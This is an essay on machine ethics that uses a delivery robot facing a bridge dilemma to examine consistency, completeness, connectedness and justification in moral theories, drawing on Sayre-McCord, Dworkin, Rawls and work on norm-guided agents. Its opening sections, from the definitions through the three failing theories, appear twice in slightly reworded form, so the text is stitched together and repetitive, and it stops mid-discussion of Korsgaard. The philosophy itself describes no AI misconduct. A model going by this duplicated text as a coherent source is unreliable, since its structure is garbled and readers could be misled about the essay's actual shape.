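# Consistency and justification as demands on the moral theory an agent constructs and acts on

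## What it means for a moral theory to be consistent and to justify a choice

A moral theory is a set of norms or principles, together with any ranking or reasons that connect them, from which an agent can work out what it ought to do. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do in given circumstances. Philosophers commonly expect a moral theory never to impose requirements that the agent cannot meet together, and to provide reasons for the choices it leads to. Designers of robots and software agents face the same expectations whenever they build norms into a machine.

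The demands for consistency and justification can conflict. An agent can always end a clash between norms by dropping one of them, but it may then have no reason to offer for what it does. If it keeps every norm, it may have a reason for each of two opposite acts. Moral philosophers, deontic logicians (who study reasoning about obligation and permission) and researchers in machine ethics (who study how machines should behave towards people) disagree about how far to relax either demand.

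### The bridge case

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, describe a robot that has to carry a package from a northern shore to a southern one over a narrow bridge. People wandering about the area sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot drives onto a spot on the bridge where somebody is standing, it knocks that person in. If one person is on the bridge and another is in the water beyond, the robot cannot reach the second without pushing the first in.

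Three norms apply to the robot:

- Deliver the package.
- Do not push anyone into the water.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

In the original version, the second norm is to wait in front of the bridge while somebody is on it. Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, develops the example further and replaces this norm with the duty not to push, which is closer to the reason waiting is right.

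The package can wait, so the hard conflict is between not pushing the person on the bridge and rescuing the swimmer. Dargasz points out that intuitions about this conflict depend on how likely the push is, how much harm it would do, and whether the robot could wait for the bridge to clear and still reach the swimmer in time. Suppose the push is certain and would endanger the life of the person on the bridge, but the swimmer will die if the robot waits.

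### What a moral theory is, and who builds it

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogues on Moral Theories*, give a definition spare enough for a computer to use. A moral theory is a pair T = ⟨R, ≽⟩, where R is a set of rules and ≽ is a superiority relation, that is, a record of which rules prevail over which. Each rule has the form ψ₁, …, ψₙ ⇒ φ, meaning that when the conditions ψ₁ to ψₙ hold, φ follows unless something defeats it. The two norms that clash on the bridge look like this when both are put in terms of the one act that divides them:

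r₁: someone is on the bridge ⇒ do not cross

r₂: someone is drowning ⇒ cross

The relation ≽ may rank r₁ and r₂ in either order or leave them unranked. The definition doesn't require a reason for the ranking, but philosophers tend to want one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), a moral theory should also explain why an act has the moral quality it has, which an ordering of rules alone cannot do.

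To construct a moral theory is to build it by a procedure from judgements, norms or agreements, rather than derive it from independent moral facts. The contrast goes back to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In his natural model, moral intuitions are clues to truths that already exist, much like observations in science, while in his constructive model they are parts of the theory being built. Governatori and colleagues set aside the discovery of moral truths and let a group of agents propose theories to one another and choose among them. The robot of Baum and colleagues builds its theory from corrections, adding a norm when a judge tells it what it ought to have done and why. In neither case can the builder defend the theory by showing that it matches a moral fact, so the defence has to come from the procedure or from the structure of the resulting theory.

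"Autonomous" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in discussions of moral machines. In engineering, an autonomous system can operate and make decisions, to a certain extent, without supervision (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*). The delivery robot is autonomous in this sense. In Kantian ethics, an agent is autonomous if it acts on norms it gives itself. Governatori and colleagues describe this as a capacity to adopt right and universal norms of behaviour, and they contrast it with law, whose norms bind people through outside factors such as coercion. The robot falls short of this because other people supply its norms. Charisi and colleagues also observe that the motive for a machine to behave well comes from its designers, its users and the regulators who oversee both. A person who thinks the matter through and resolves never to push anyone off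 a bridge has to be satisfied with that norm herself, whereas the robot's norms have to satisfy other people, who need some way to check them.

### Consistency, completeness and connectedness

A set of statements is logically consistent if it does not imply both a claim and its denial. A moral theory has a different property, freedom from conflicting directives, if the agent can always do everything the theory requires. "Do not push" and "rescue the drowning" do not contradict each other as stated, and on most days the robot can obey both, but where two people happen to be can make that impossible. Whether such a conflict counts as a contradiction depends on the logic. Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, notes that it does in standard deontic logic, but that suitable adjustments let a logician state both duties without contradiction. He does not think the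 adjustments save the theory. He calls a theory consistent only if it will never, even in principle, generate conflicting directives, a usage that suits an agent that has to act.

The words "even in principle" make this a strict test. Sayre-McCord imagines that God has arranged the world so that nobody ever faces a situation where their principles conflict. He grants that the theory would then be consistent in practice, but it would still fail the test, because something outside the theory prevents the conflicts. High railings along the bridge would protect the robot from such conflicts in the same way. A theory with only one norm can also fail. "Always help those in need" can produce orders that nobody can jointly obey, as when two people are drowning at opposite ends of the bridge.

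For Sayre-McCord, consistency is one of three conditions that together make a theory coherent. Another is completeness, which requires the theory to answer every moral question it recognises as legitimate. This limit means the robot's theory need not settle the ethics of inheritance, but it also makes completeness easy to achieve for a theory that recognises very few questions. An answer need not single out one act. Some theories only mark certain acts as wrong and leave a range of others open, so "you may do either" counts as an answer, but giving no verdict does not.

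The remaining condition is connectedness. Every principle must justify, or be justified by, some other principle in the theory, and no group of principles may be unconnected to the rest. A theory can be consistent without meeting this condition. Suppose the robot's designers add a priority rule, a rule fixing which of two conflicting norms prevails, and it puts rescuing ahead of not pushing. This removes the conflict, but if the designers have no reason for putting rescuing first, the theory is still not connected. If their reason is, say, that the robot should always give people the best overall chance of survival, then that becomes the principle that justifies both norms.

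Sayre-McCord draws a strong conclusion from this. A coherent theory must in effect have a single first principle. He considers the possibility of several principles that can never meet, one for when a condition holds and another for when it does not, and replies that such a set is just one longer principle written out in parts. His model of a coherent theory is traditional utilitarianism, in which the instruction to maximise the good settles all conflicts, stands behind every lower rule and answers every question. Whether it answers them well is another matter. Coherence as he defines it concerns only how the principles relate to one another, and a theory could have it without producing a single verdict that anybody finds plausible. (Other writers also use the word for the fit between a theory and people's considered judgements, which is what the method of reflective equilibrium aims at.)

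### Three things called justification

A justification of an act has to support the act as right, while an explanation may only describe how it came about. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses this difference for machines trained by reinforcement learning, a technique in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The true explanation of what such a machine did may be that the act maximised the reward, but this gives the person on the bridge no grounds for thinking the push was right.

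Even with explanations out of the way, the word covers three relations, and a theory can do well on one and badly on another.

Governatori and colleagues define a conclusion as "justified" by a theory if the argument for it holds up against the counterarguments that the theory allows. If r₂ outranks r₁, "cross" is a justified conclusion for the robot, even if the ranking is silly. Baum and colleagues therefore separate two standards. An act is internally justified when the agent's reasons, taken together, favour it, and externally justified when the reasons that in fact exist favour it. A robot that has never learned that drowning matters might be internally justified in rolling past the swimmer, so internal justification is not enough.

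So one also has to ask what justifies the theory. In the framework of Governatori and colleagues, a theory is morally justified when it results from a dialogue run on a recognised moral criterion, and their example suggests that the result depends heavily on which criterion is used. Three people, one with a high salary, one rich through tax evasion and one poor, live under rules that give them utilities of 3, 1 and 1. A proposal for slightly higher taxes on the rich, harsh punishment for evasion and subsidies for the poor would yield 2, 0 and 6, the largest total. A version with lighter penalties for fraud would yield 2, 2 and 2, the best result for whoever is worst off. An amnesty for tax evaders would yield 3, 3 and 1, and is the only change that leaves nobody with less than before. Each proposal can be justified by a respectable procedure, and the framework is not meant to choose between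 the procedures.

Finally, one agent can justify an act to another in conversation, and success depends partly on who is listening. Knoks and Slavkovik remark that we may accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves us a vegan lunch, but would be less ready to accept it from a machine. On the bridge, the audience might be the person in the robot's way, the swimmer's family, or an inspector the following week. A sound derivation from r₂ might satisfy the inspector but mean nothing to the others. The robot could also satisfy everyone with a reason that played no part in its decision.

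### Three theories that fail the robot

The robot of Baum and colleagues begins with a moral theory that has no norms, only an empty set of rules and an empty ranking. It receives no directives, so it cannot receive conflicting ones. Whether the theory is complete is debatable. If everything that no norm forbids is permissible, then every action is permissible under the theory. If not, no questions arise within the theory, so none are left unanswered. The theory justifies nothing on either reading. When someone is in the water, the robot continues its delivery, which it pursues for its training reward, and its theory contains no consideration for or against doing so.

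Although nobody proposes using an empty theory, designers do propose deleting a norm to remove a conflict, which creates a milder form of the same defect. Deleting "do not push" gives the robot one clear order at the bridge and a reason for it. But the theory then gives no reason against pushing in any other situation, including when pushing would merely save time. The choice of which norm to delete also needs defending, because deleting "rescue" would have removed the conflict just as effectively.

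Baum and colleagues consider a robot whose moral theory contains every norm but no ranking, so it has r₁ and r₂ but nothing to determine which prevails. The robot finds two sets of obligations, one containing the duty to wait and the other the duty to rescue. It can carry out either set but not both, so it picks one at random. Dargasz explains that the random choice is meant to prevent the kind of paralysis that befell Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally attractive piles of hay.

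This solution has some merit. The robot's duty is now to "wait or rescue", which it can fulfil, and a real reason supports whichever act it performs. If an act is justified whenever some undefeated reason supports it, then the robot's act is justified. But the robot has no reason to do that act rather than the other. The swimmer's family will be told, truthfully, that the reasons to wait and to save her were equally good, and that the robot chose at random.

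The same two rules give a different result under the method of Governatori and colleagues, in which one argument attacks another if their conclusions contradict each other and the rule under attack is not superior. Because the rules are unranked, the argument for crossing and the argument against it attack each other. The method accepts an argument only if arguments it has already accepted can defend it. At the bridge there are none, so neither "cross" nor "do not cross" is justified. One formal treatment of an unranked theory thus supports both acts and another supports neither, because they differ on whether an unresolved reason can support an act. I see no fact about the bridge that could show which treatment is correct.

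## What it means for a moral theory to be consistent and to justify a choice

A moral theory is a set of norms or principles, together with any ranking or reasons that connect them, from which an agent can work out what it ought to do. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do in given circumstances. Philosophers commonly expect that a moral theory will never require a combination of actions the agent cannot carry out, and that it will provide reasons for the choices it leads to. People who design robots and software agents face the same two expectations whenever they build norms into a machine.

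The demands for consistency and justification can conflict. An agent can always resolve a conflict between norms by dropping one of them, but it may then have no reason for what it does. If it keeps every norm, it may have a reason for each of two opposite acts. Moral philosophers, deontic logicians (who study reasoning about obligation and permission) and researchers in machine ethics (who study how machines should behave towards people) disagree about how far to relax either demand.

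### The bridge case

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that must carry a package from a northern shore to a southern one over a narrow bridge. People wander about the area and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot drives onto an occupied spot on the bridge, it knocks the person there into the water. Suppose one person is on the bridge and another is in the water beyond, so that the robot cannot reach the second without pushing the first in.

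Three norms apply to the robot:

- Deliver the package.
- Do not push anyone into the water.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

In the original version of the example, the norm about the bridge is an instruction to wait while somebody is on it. Dargasz (2025) develops the example further in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, and replaces this instruction with the duty not to push, which is closer to why waiting is right.

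Delivery causes little trouble, since the package can wait. The hard conflict is between not pushing and rescuing. Dargasz points out that intuitions about this conflict depend on how likely the push is, how much harm it would do, and whether the robot could avoid it and still reach the swimmer in time. Suppose the push is certain and would endanger the life of the person pushed, but the swimmer will die if the robot waits.

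### What a moral theory is, and who builds it

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogues on Moral Theories*, give a definition spare enough for a computer to use. A moral theory is a pair T = ⟨R, ≽⟩, where R is a set of rules and ≽ is a superiority relation, that is, a record of which rules prevail over which. Each rule has the form ψ₁, …, ψₙ ⇒ φ, meaning that the conditions ψ₁ to ψₙ support the conclusion φ. The two norms that clash on the bridge look like this, with both stated in terms of the one act that divides them:

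r₁: someone is on the bridge ⇒ do not cross

r₂: someone is drowning ⇒ cross

The relation ≽ may rank r₂ above r₁, rank r₁ above r₂, or leave them unranked. The definition doesn't require a reason for the ranking, but philosophers tend to want one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), a moral theory should also explain why an act has the moral quality it has, which an ordering of rules alone cannot do.

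A constructed theory is built by a procedure from judgements, norms or agreements, rather than read off independent moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a version of this contrast to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. On what he called the natural model, moral intuitions are like scientific observations, clues to truths that already exist. On the constructive model, intuitions are parts of the theory being built. Governatori and colleagues set aside the discovery of moral truths and let a group of agents propose theories to one another and choose among them. The robot of Baum and colleagues builds its theory from corrections, adding a norm when a judge tells it what it ought to have done and why. In neither case can the builder defend the theory by pointing to a moral fact it gets right, so the defence has to rest on the procedure or on the structure of the resulting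 theory.

"Autonomous" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in discussions of moral machines. In engineering, an autonomous system is one that can operate and make decisions, to a certain extent, without supervision, as Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) define it in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*. The delivery robot meets this definition. In Kantian ethics, an agent is autonomous if it acts on norms it gives itself. Governatori and colleagues describe this as a capacity to adopt right and universal norms of behaviour, and they contrast it with law, whose norms bind people through outside factors such as coercion. The robot falls short of Kantian autonomy because other people supply its norms, and, as Charisi and colleagues observe, the motive for a machine to behave well comes from its designers, its users and the regulators. A person who decides on reflection never to push anyone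 off a bridge has to satisfy herself that the norm is a good one, whereas the robot's norms have to satisfy other people, who need some way to check them.

### Consistency, completeness and connectedness

A set of statements is logically consistent if it does not imply both a claim and its denial. A theory has a different property, freedom from conflicting directives, if the agent can always do everything the theory tells it to do. "Do not push" and "rescue the drowning" do not contradict each other by themselves, and a robot can usually obey both. They conflict when two people happen to be positioned so that the robot cannot rescue one without pushing the other. Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, notes that such a conflict is a contradiction in standard deontic logic, but that suitable adjustments to the logic let one state both duties without contradiction.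 He does not think the adjustments make the theory consistent. In his usage, which suits an agent that has to act, a theory is consistent only if it will never, even in principle, generate conflicting directives.

The words "even in principle" make this a strict test. Sayre-McCord imagines that God has arranged the world so that nobody ever faces a situation in which their principles clash. He allows that this would be a practical sort of consistency, but the theory would still fail the test because something outside it prevents the clash. If a town council put up high railings along the bridge, it would be helping the robot in the same way. A theory with only one norm can also fail. When two people are drowning at opposite ends of the bridge, "Always help those in need" can produce orders that nobody can jointly obey.

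For Sayre-McCord, consistency is one of three conditions that together make a theory coherent. Another is completeness, which requires the theory to answer every moral question it recognises as legitimate. The restriction to recognised questions makes this demand realistic, since the robot's theory need not settle the ethics of inheritance. It also means that a theory can be complete more easily by recognising very few questions. An answer need not single out one act. Some theories only mark certain acts as wrong and leave a range of others open, so "you may do either" counts as an answer, but a theory that gives no verdict on a question it recognises is incomplete.

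The remaining condition is connectedness. Every principle must justify, or be justified by, some other principle in the theory, and no group of principles may be unconnected to the rest. Suppose the robot's designers add a priority rule, which fixes which of two conflicting norms prevails, and rank rescuing above not pushing. This removes the conflict on the bridge. But if the designers can't explain why rescuing comes first, the theory is not connected, even though its norms no longer conflict. If they can explain it, say by the principle that the robot should always give people the best overall chance of survival, then that principle now justifies both norms.

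Sayre-McCord draws a strong conclusion from this. A coherent theory must in effect have a single first principle. He considers the possibility of several principles that can never meet, one for when a condition holds and another for when it does not, and replies that such a set amounts to one longer principle. His model of a coherent theory is traditional utilitarianism, in which the instruction to maximise the good settles all conflicts, stands behind every lower rule and answers every question. Whether it answers them well is another matter. Coherence as he defines it concerns only how the principles relate to one another, and a theory could have it without producing a single verdict that anybody finds plausible. (Other writers also use the word for the fit between a theory and people's considered judgements, which is what the method of reflective equilibrium aims at.)

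### Three things called justification

A justification has to support an act as right, while an explanation may only describe how the act came about. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss this difference for reinforcement learning, a technique in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. If we ask why such a machine did something, the true answer may be that doing so maximised the reward. That answer explains the act but gives the person on the bridge no grounds for thinking the push was right.

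Even with explanations out of the way, the word covers three relations, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

Governatori and colleagues define precisely how a theory can justify an act. They call a conclusion "justified" if the argument for it withstands the counterarguments that the same theory allows. If r₂ outranks r₁, "cross" is a justified conclusion for the robot, even if the ranking is unreasonable. Baum and colleagues therefore separate two standards. An act is internally justified when the reasons the agent has, taken together, favour it, and externally justified when the reasons that in fact exist favour it. A robot that has never learned that drowning matters might meet the internal standard as it rolls past the swimmer, but meeting that standard alone is not enough.

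A moral theory also needs to be justified. In the framework of Governatori and colleagues, a theory is morally justified when it results from a dialogue in which the agents choose by a recognised moral criterion, and their example suggests how much depends on that criterion. Three people, one with a high salary, one rich through tax evasion and one poor, live under rules that give them utilities of 3, 1 and 1. One proposal combines slightly higher taxes on the rich, harsh punishment for evasion and subsidies for the poor, which would yield 2, 0 and 6. A version with lighter penalties for fraud yields 2, 2 and 2, and an amnesty for tax evaders yields 3, 3 and 1. The harsh proposal has the largest total, the lenient version is best for whoever is worst off, and the amnesty is the only change that leaves nobody with less than before. Each can be justified by a respectable procedure, and the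 framework is not intended to choose between the procedures.

Finally, one agent can justify an act to another in conversation, and whether this succeeds depends partly on who is listening. Knoks and Slavkovik remark that we may accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves us a vegan lunch, but would be less ready to accept it from a machine. On the bridge, the audience might be the person in the robot's way, the swimmer's family, or an inspector the following week. A sound derivation from r₂ might satisfy the inspector but mean nothing to the others. A reason that played no part in the robot's decision could also satisfy all of them.

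### Three theories that fail the robot

The robot of Baum and colleagues begins with no norms, so its set of rules and its ranking are both empty. It cannot receive conflicting directives, because it receives none. One can argue either way about whether its theory is complete. If everything that no norm forbids is permissible, the answer to every question is "permissible". If not, no questions arise under the theory, so none go unanswered. On either reading, the theory justifies nothing. When someone is in the water, the robot carries on with its delivery, which it pursues for its training reward, and its theory contains no consideration for or against doing so.

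Nobody proposes an empty theory for actual use, but deleting a single norm to remove a conflict has a milder form of the same defect. If "do not push" is deleted, the robot has one clear order at the bridge and a reason for it. But then nothing in the theory counts against pushing, even on days when pushing would merely save time. The choice of which norm to delete also needs defending, since deleting "rescue" would have removed the conflict just as effectively.

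Baum and colleagues consider the case where the robot keeps r₁ and r₂ with no ranking between them. The robot finds two sets of obligations, one containing the duty to wait and the other the duty to rescue. It can carry out either set but not both, so it picks one at random. Dargasz explains that the random choice is meant to keep the robot from getting stuck like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally attractive piles of hay.

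This solution has some merit because it gives the robot a duty it can fulfil, "wait or rescue", and a real reason for whichever act it performs. If any undefeated reason is enough to justify an act, the robot's act is justified. But the robot has no reason to do that act instead of the other. If it waits, the swimmer's family will learn that it had a reason to wait and a reason to save her, that neither outranked the other, and that it chose by drawing lots.

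The same two rules give a different result under the method of Governatori and colleagues. There, one argument attacks another if their conclusions contradict each other and the rule under attack is not superior. With no ranking, the arguments for and against crossing attack each other. The method accepts an argument only if arguments it has already accepted can defend it, and at the bridge there are none. Neither "cross" nor "do not cross" is therefore justified. So one formal treatment of an unranked theory supports both acts and another supports neither. No fact about the bridge could show which treatment is correct, because they differ over whether a reason can support an act while its conflict with an opposing reason is unresolved.

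A bare list of verdicts avoids both the silence and the deadlock. The robot can meet only four situations that differ with respect to the two moral norms, and a designer could write down what to do in each. Here are two such lists.

| Situation | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the bridge, nobody in the water | Deliver | Deliver |
| Someone in the water only | Rescue | Rescue |
| Someone on the bridge only | Wait | Wait |
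| Someone on the bridge and someone in the water | Wait | Rescue |

Each list is consistent, since it gives one act per situation, and complete for the questions it recognises. The lists differ on the only hard case, and neither contains anything that would count against the other. Because the rows are unconnected, one could change the last row of List A to match List B without changing the rows above it. According to Sayre-McCord, this is the sort of reason many philosophers have refused to call a mere list of commands a theory.

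In the two middle rows, the left-hand column does give the reason for the verdict, as when "Someone is in the water" stands beside "rescue". In the last row both facts appear, but we can't tell from the entry "wait" whether the person on the bridge counted for more, the swimmer counted for nothing, or the designer chose arbitrarily. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish overall verdicts from the contributory reasons that are missing here. An overall verdict, such as "required" or "permissible", reflects everything relevant in the situation, while a contributory reason counts for or against an act without settling the matter. They report general agreement that explaining an overall verdict requires appealing to contributory reasons. In their example, you can save a drowning child or keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner. You should save the child, but the promise still counts, which explains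 why you feel you owe your friend an apology. A robot that follows List B has no basis for concluding that it owes anything to the person it pushed.

Such lists also exist outside philosophy. A reinforcement learner produces a policy, a mapping from states to actions, which amounts to a very long list. It learns this policy from a reward function, but Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that a single reward can replace reasons. Several reasons usually bear on one act, and they come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, while rewards are numbers that can always be added up.

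Most disagreement in the literature is about how far to move away from these three theories, and in which direction. One question is how much consistency an agent needs. Sayre-McCord describes one model in which the principles of an agent's working theory, the one it has now and acts on, must already be consistent. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) allows conflicts to remain and has the agent choose the decision that minimises weighted norm violations. Some philosophers go further and accept that morality itself may contain conflicts.

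Another question is how complete a moral theory must be before an agent acts on it. The agent could refuse to act on any theory that leaves moral questions open, or it could act on the principles it can defend and admit the gaps. The robot cannot put off every answer, because the swimmer has only a few minutes.

What counts as a reason is also unsettled. Dargasz lists several accounts: a reason is a fact that belongs in deliberation, one that helps determine whether an act is right, one that stands in the proper relation to a valuable end, or something that can't be informatively defined. Suppose the robot should cross because someone is drowning. A utilitarian would say the drowning counts in favour of crossing because of its bad consequences, while a Kantian would appeal to respect for the person's dignity. Views differ on whether the robot can justify its choice by citing the drowning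 alone, or must also be able to explain why the drowning counts in favour of crossing.

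## The case for acting only on a complete and coherent theory

The strictest view is that an agent should act only on a moral theory that it can state and that is consistent, complete and connected. On this view, designers should not send the robot out with r₁ and r₂ unranked, or with a bare list of verdicts, because they could not account for what it would do when one person is on the bridge and another is in the water. Ronald Dworkin defends a position of this kind in "The Original Position" (1973), an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice that he later reprinted as "Justice and Rights" in *Taking Rights Seriously*.

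### Dworkin's doctrine of responsibility

Dworkin illustrates his natural and constructive models with a pile of bones. On the natural model, someone who reasons about justice is like a natural historian reconstructing a real animal from the bones. On the constructive model, he is like a sculptor carving whatever animal best fits the pile, without assuming that it ever lived. Dworkin compares the sculptor to a judge who hears a claim to a right of privacy that no court has yet recognised. The judge looks for principles that would justify the earlier decisions and also settle the new case. He follows those decisions because he feels responsible for being consistent with them, not because he treats them as glimpses of moral reality.

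The choice of model matters most when convictions clash. Dworkin imagines an official who thinks it unjust to punish attempted murder as severely as successful murder, but who also thinks that guilt depends only on intention. He can find no principles that reconcile the two convictions. On the natural model, he may keep acting on both, as an astronomer keeps sound observations that no current theory explains. On the constructive model, he has to give up the inconsistent position, even if he hopes to find better principles later. Dworkin bases this requirement on a doctrine of responsibility, which holds that people must fit the judgements they act on into a coherent programme, and that decisions "must never outstrip an official's ability to account for" them in a theory of justice.

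Acting only on a complete and coherent theory can require a serious sacrifice. Suppose a utilitarian theory captures all of someone's settled convictions except one, that slavery would be wrong even if it increased utility. He may have to set that conviction aside even though he still holds it after calm reflection. On the natural model this would be cheating, like a naturalist rubbing out footprints that don't fit his account of the animal. The constructive model lets him exclude the conviction from his programme of action without calling it false.

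Dworkin qualifies the demand for coherence in two ways. People should be slower to give up the convictions they are surest of, so someone who is very sure that slavery is wrong might give up utilitarianism rather than that conviction. The unifying principle must also have some appeal of its own. If a group's moral convictions turned out merely to keep one class in power, that would discredit the convictions rather than recommend class rule as a principle.

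Readers differ on how much the doctrine requires. Dworkin asks people to proceed on "the best program they can now fashion", which sounds like less than a complete theory. Sayre-McCord takes him to mean that agents must have a fully coherent theory and treat its verdicts as final until a better one is available. He admits that this reading is not immediately clear from Dworkin's words, but thinks no weaker notion of coherence would justify the constraints that many philosophers place on moral theories. Dworkin also hesitates over who has the responsibility, saying that it falls on people generally, or at least on officials with power over others. The people who decide how a robot will treat strangers on a bridge have similar power.

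### Fairness and the abuse of power

Dworkin's reasons for requiring coherence come from political morality, not from a claim that coherence makes a theory true. One reason is that he thinks it unfair for officials to act except on a general public theory that holds them to consistency and lets others predict, test and debate what they do. Suppose the official in his example gives one attempted murderer a light sentence because nobody died, and another a heavy sentence because intention is what counts. The official sincerely believes both reasons, but he cannot justify the longer sentence to the second prisoner.

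The other reason is that an official who can appeal to a unique intuition can use it to hide prejudice or self-interest. If he has to cite a general principle, he must be ready to apply it to his friends. Sayre-McCord finds a similar worry in the philosopher Peter Geach, who feared that asking for anything less would make people lax. He also cites Richard Wasserstrom, who held that rational justification must continue until it reveals the ultimate premise of a decision. The owner of a delivery robot profits from fast deliveries and might find it convenient to call a particular push by the robot an exception.

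Both arguments count against deciding case by case, but they support the rest of the strict view less strongly. A company that published List B and kept to it would treat like cases alike, and anyone could predict what its robot would do. The list would give people nothing to debate, so fairness as Dworkin understands it does favour adding reasons. But it is harder to see how the second prisoner would benefit if the official also had a theory of inheritance.

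Weissbord, in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, objects that the constructive model leaves justice a matter of opinion. Dworkin had tried to preempt this charge by observing that people who use the model hold their convictions sincerely, and that the model is neutral on whether those convictions are objectively true. Weissbord answers that people can be equally sincere on the natural model, and that Dworkin assumes without argument that his model is compatible with moral truth. This is a good objection to the view that a coherent programme must be correct. It does less damage to the claim that powerful people should bind themselves to one, since the arguments from fairness and abuse would hold even if nobody knew which convictions were true.

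Dworkin counts the model's independence from moral truth as an advantage for groups. A community can build its theory from the convictions that all its members share, or from every conviction that any of them holds. On the natural model, each member would complain that the group had either counted false observations or ignored accurate ones. Engineers who disagree about the bridge would face the same complaint if they treated their convictions as observations.

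### The priority problem

Rawls has a different reason for wanting a theory that settles conflicts among its principles. He uses "intuitionism" for the view that there are several first principles and no rule for weighing them, so that people must strike whatever balance seems right. Two people might agree that a society should produce as much satisfaction as possible and distribute it equally, but give these aims different weights. When a policy would increase total satisfaction but distribute it less equally, one supports it and the other opposes it. If nobody can explain the weights by reasonable ethical criteria, Rawls writes in a passage that Sayre-McCord quotes, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". He calls an intuitionist theory half a conception of justice.

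John Stuart Mill had already asked for something similar in *Utilitarianism*. In the sentence Sayre-McCord quotes, Mill says that morality should have one fundamental principle at its root or, if there are several, "a determinate order of precedence among them". A theory can supply the order by ranking its principles, weighting them or including a decision procedure. Rawls ranks his principles so that a society must satisfy the principle of equal liberty before it turns to the one about economic inequality. If the robot's designers ranked "do not push" first in this way, the robot would look for a rescue only among the acts that push nobody.

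If the designers had chosen that ranking by tossing a coin, it would still satisfy Mill's words but not Rawls, because the designers could not explain why refraining from pushing comes first.

An intuitionist can reply that reasons have to end somewhere. A utilitarian can explain why one duty outweighs another, but has no deeper principle to offer someone who asks why we should maximise the good. Rawls allows that intuitionism may be true, and he wants to reduce the reliance on intuition without expecting to eliminate it. But it still matters where the reasons end. Two people who share a first principle can argue about the bridge by asking which act the principle supports. If they share only r₁ and r₂, they have nothing left to say about the one case that divides them. Rawls recognises that this is a practical problem only when people disagree. If everyone struck the same balance, it would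 hardly matter that nobody could state the principle behind it.

### From coherence to a single first principle

Requiring a reason for a ranking leads back to Sayre-McCord's conclusion that a coherent theory has a single first principle. If the robot's designers rank "do not push" and "rescue" without a reason, their theory is not connected. If a reason justifies both the ranking and the norms, that reason becomes the first principle and the two norms derive from it. According to Sayre-McCord, such considerations led both Kant and Mill to look for a single principle.

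Utilitarianism, his model of a coherent theory, shows how this works on the bridge. Suppose the robot must minimise the expected number of deaths, a simple stand-in for "maximise the good". Let p be the probability that the person it pushes will die, and q the probability that the swimmer will die if it waits. If crossing is certain to save the swimmer, the expected number of deaths is p if the robot crosses and q if it waits. The robot crosses when p < q and waits when p > q. With p = 0.3 and q = 1, it crosses.

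The theory is consistent because the robot never has to do both. It is connected because the same concern for lives explains why pushing is usually wrong and why rescuing is usually right. It is complete for cases of this kind because even when p = q it gives an answer, which is that either act is permissible. Sayre-McCord quotes Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, who trace part of utilitarianism's appeal to the prospect of resolving every moral issue by one criterion.

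The argument for a single principle has a gap, because two first principles could be connected, in Sayre-McCord's sense, by supporting the same lower rule. For example, a principle against pushing people and a principle in favor of rescuing them might each support a rule to keep the bridge clear in an emergency.

Suppose the designers then rank not pushing first because an agent is responsible above all for the harm it does itself. This reason justifies the ranking and the norm against pushing, but it does not explain why anyone should rescue a stranger. The duty to rescue is still a separate first principle, even though every part of the theory is connected to the others. If the whole arrangement counted as a single complex principle, so would any ranked set of norms. The argument rules out such arrangements only if all justification has to come from one source.

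Dworkin asks only that a well-formed theory treat "some consistent set" of goals, rights or duties as fundamental, with its members ranked or weighted. He expects one of the three kinds to dominate, but several rights could share the top place. His later book *Justice for Hedgehogs* goes further towards unity. Zipursky, in *Jurisprudence in Justice for Hedgehogs*, reads it as embracing monism about value, a view he thinks is not quite right.

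Coherence also does not determine which first principle an agent should adopt. Henry Sidgwick defended utilitarianism partly because it was coherent, but, as Sayre-McCord recounts, he found that rational egoism, the view that each person should pursue his or her own good, was coherent too. He saw no principled way to decide between them and concluded that practical reason contained a fundamental contradiction. An agent that insists on a coherent theory may therefore find two, which may require opposite actions.

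### Acting as one agent

Dworkin and Rawls are concerned with what people owe one another, but the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that an agent needs unity to act at all, even with nobody to answer to. She observes in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that a person who wants to do many things still does one of them and not another. This "raw necessity" of eliminating conflict among motives gives people practical grounds for thinking of themselves as single agents, and these grounds don't depend on any theory of what a self is made of.

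Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, holds that a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole and not from some force at work in her. On this view, if someone who is both angry and cautious shouts simply because the anger is stronger, the shout is not her action, even though she has done one thing. Korsgaard rejects what she calls Hume's Combat Model, in which reason and passion are independent sources of motivation, in favour of a Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant and in which reason and passion have different roles. *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025), a master's dissertation from Edinburgh, summarises the version in her book *Self-Constitution*. An inclination is like a proposal, and reason decides whether to act on it, much as a city makes decisions under a constitution.

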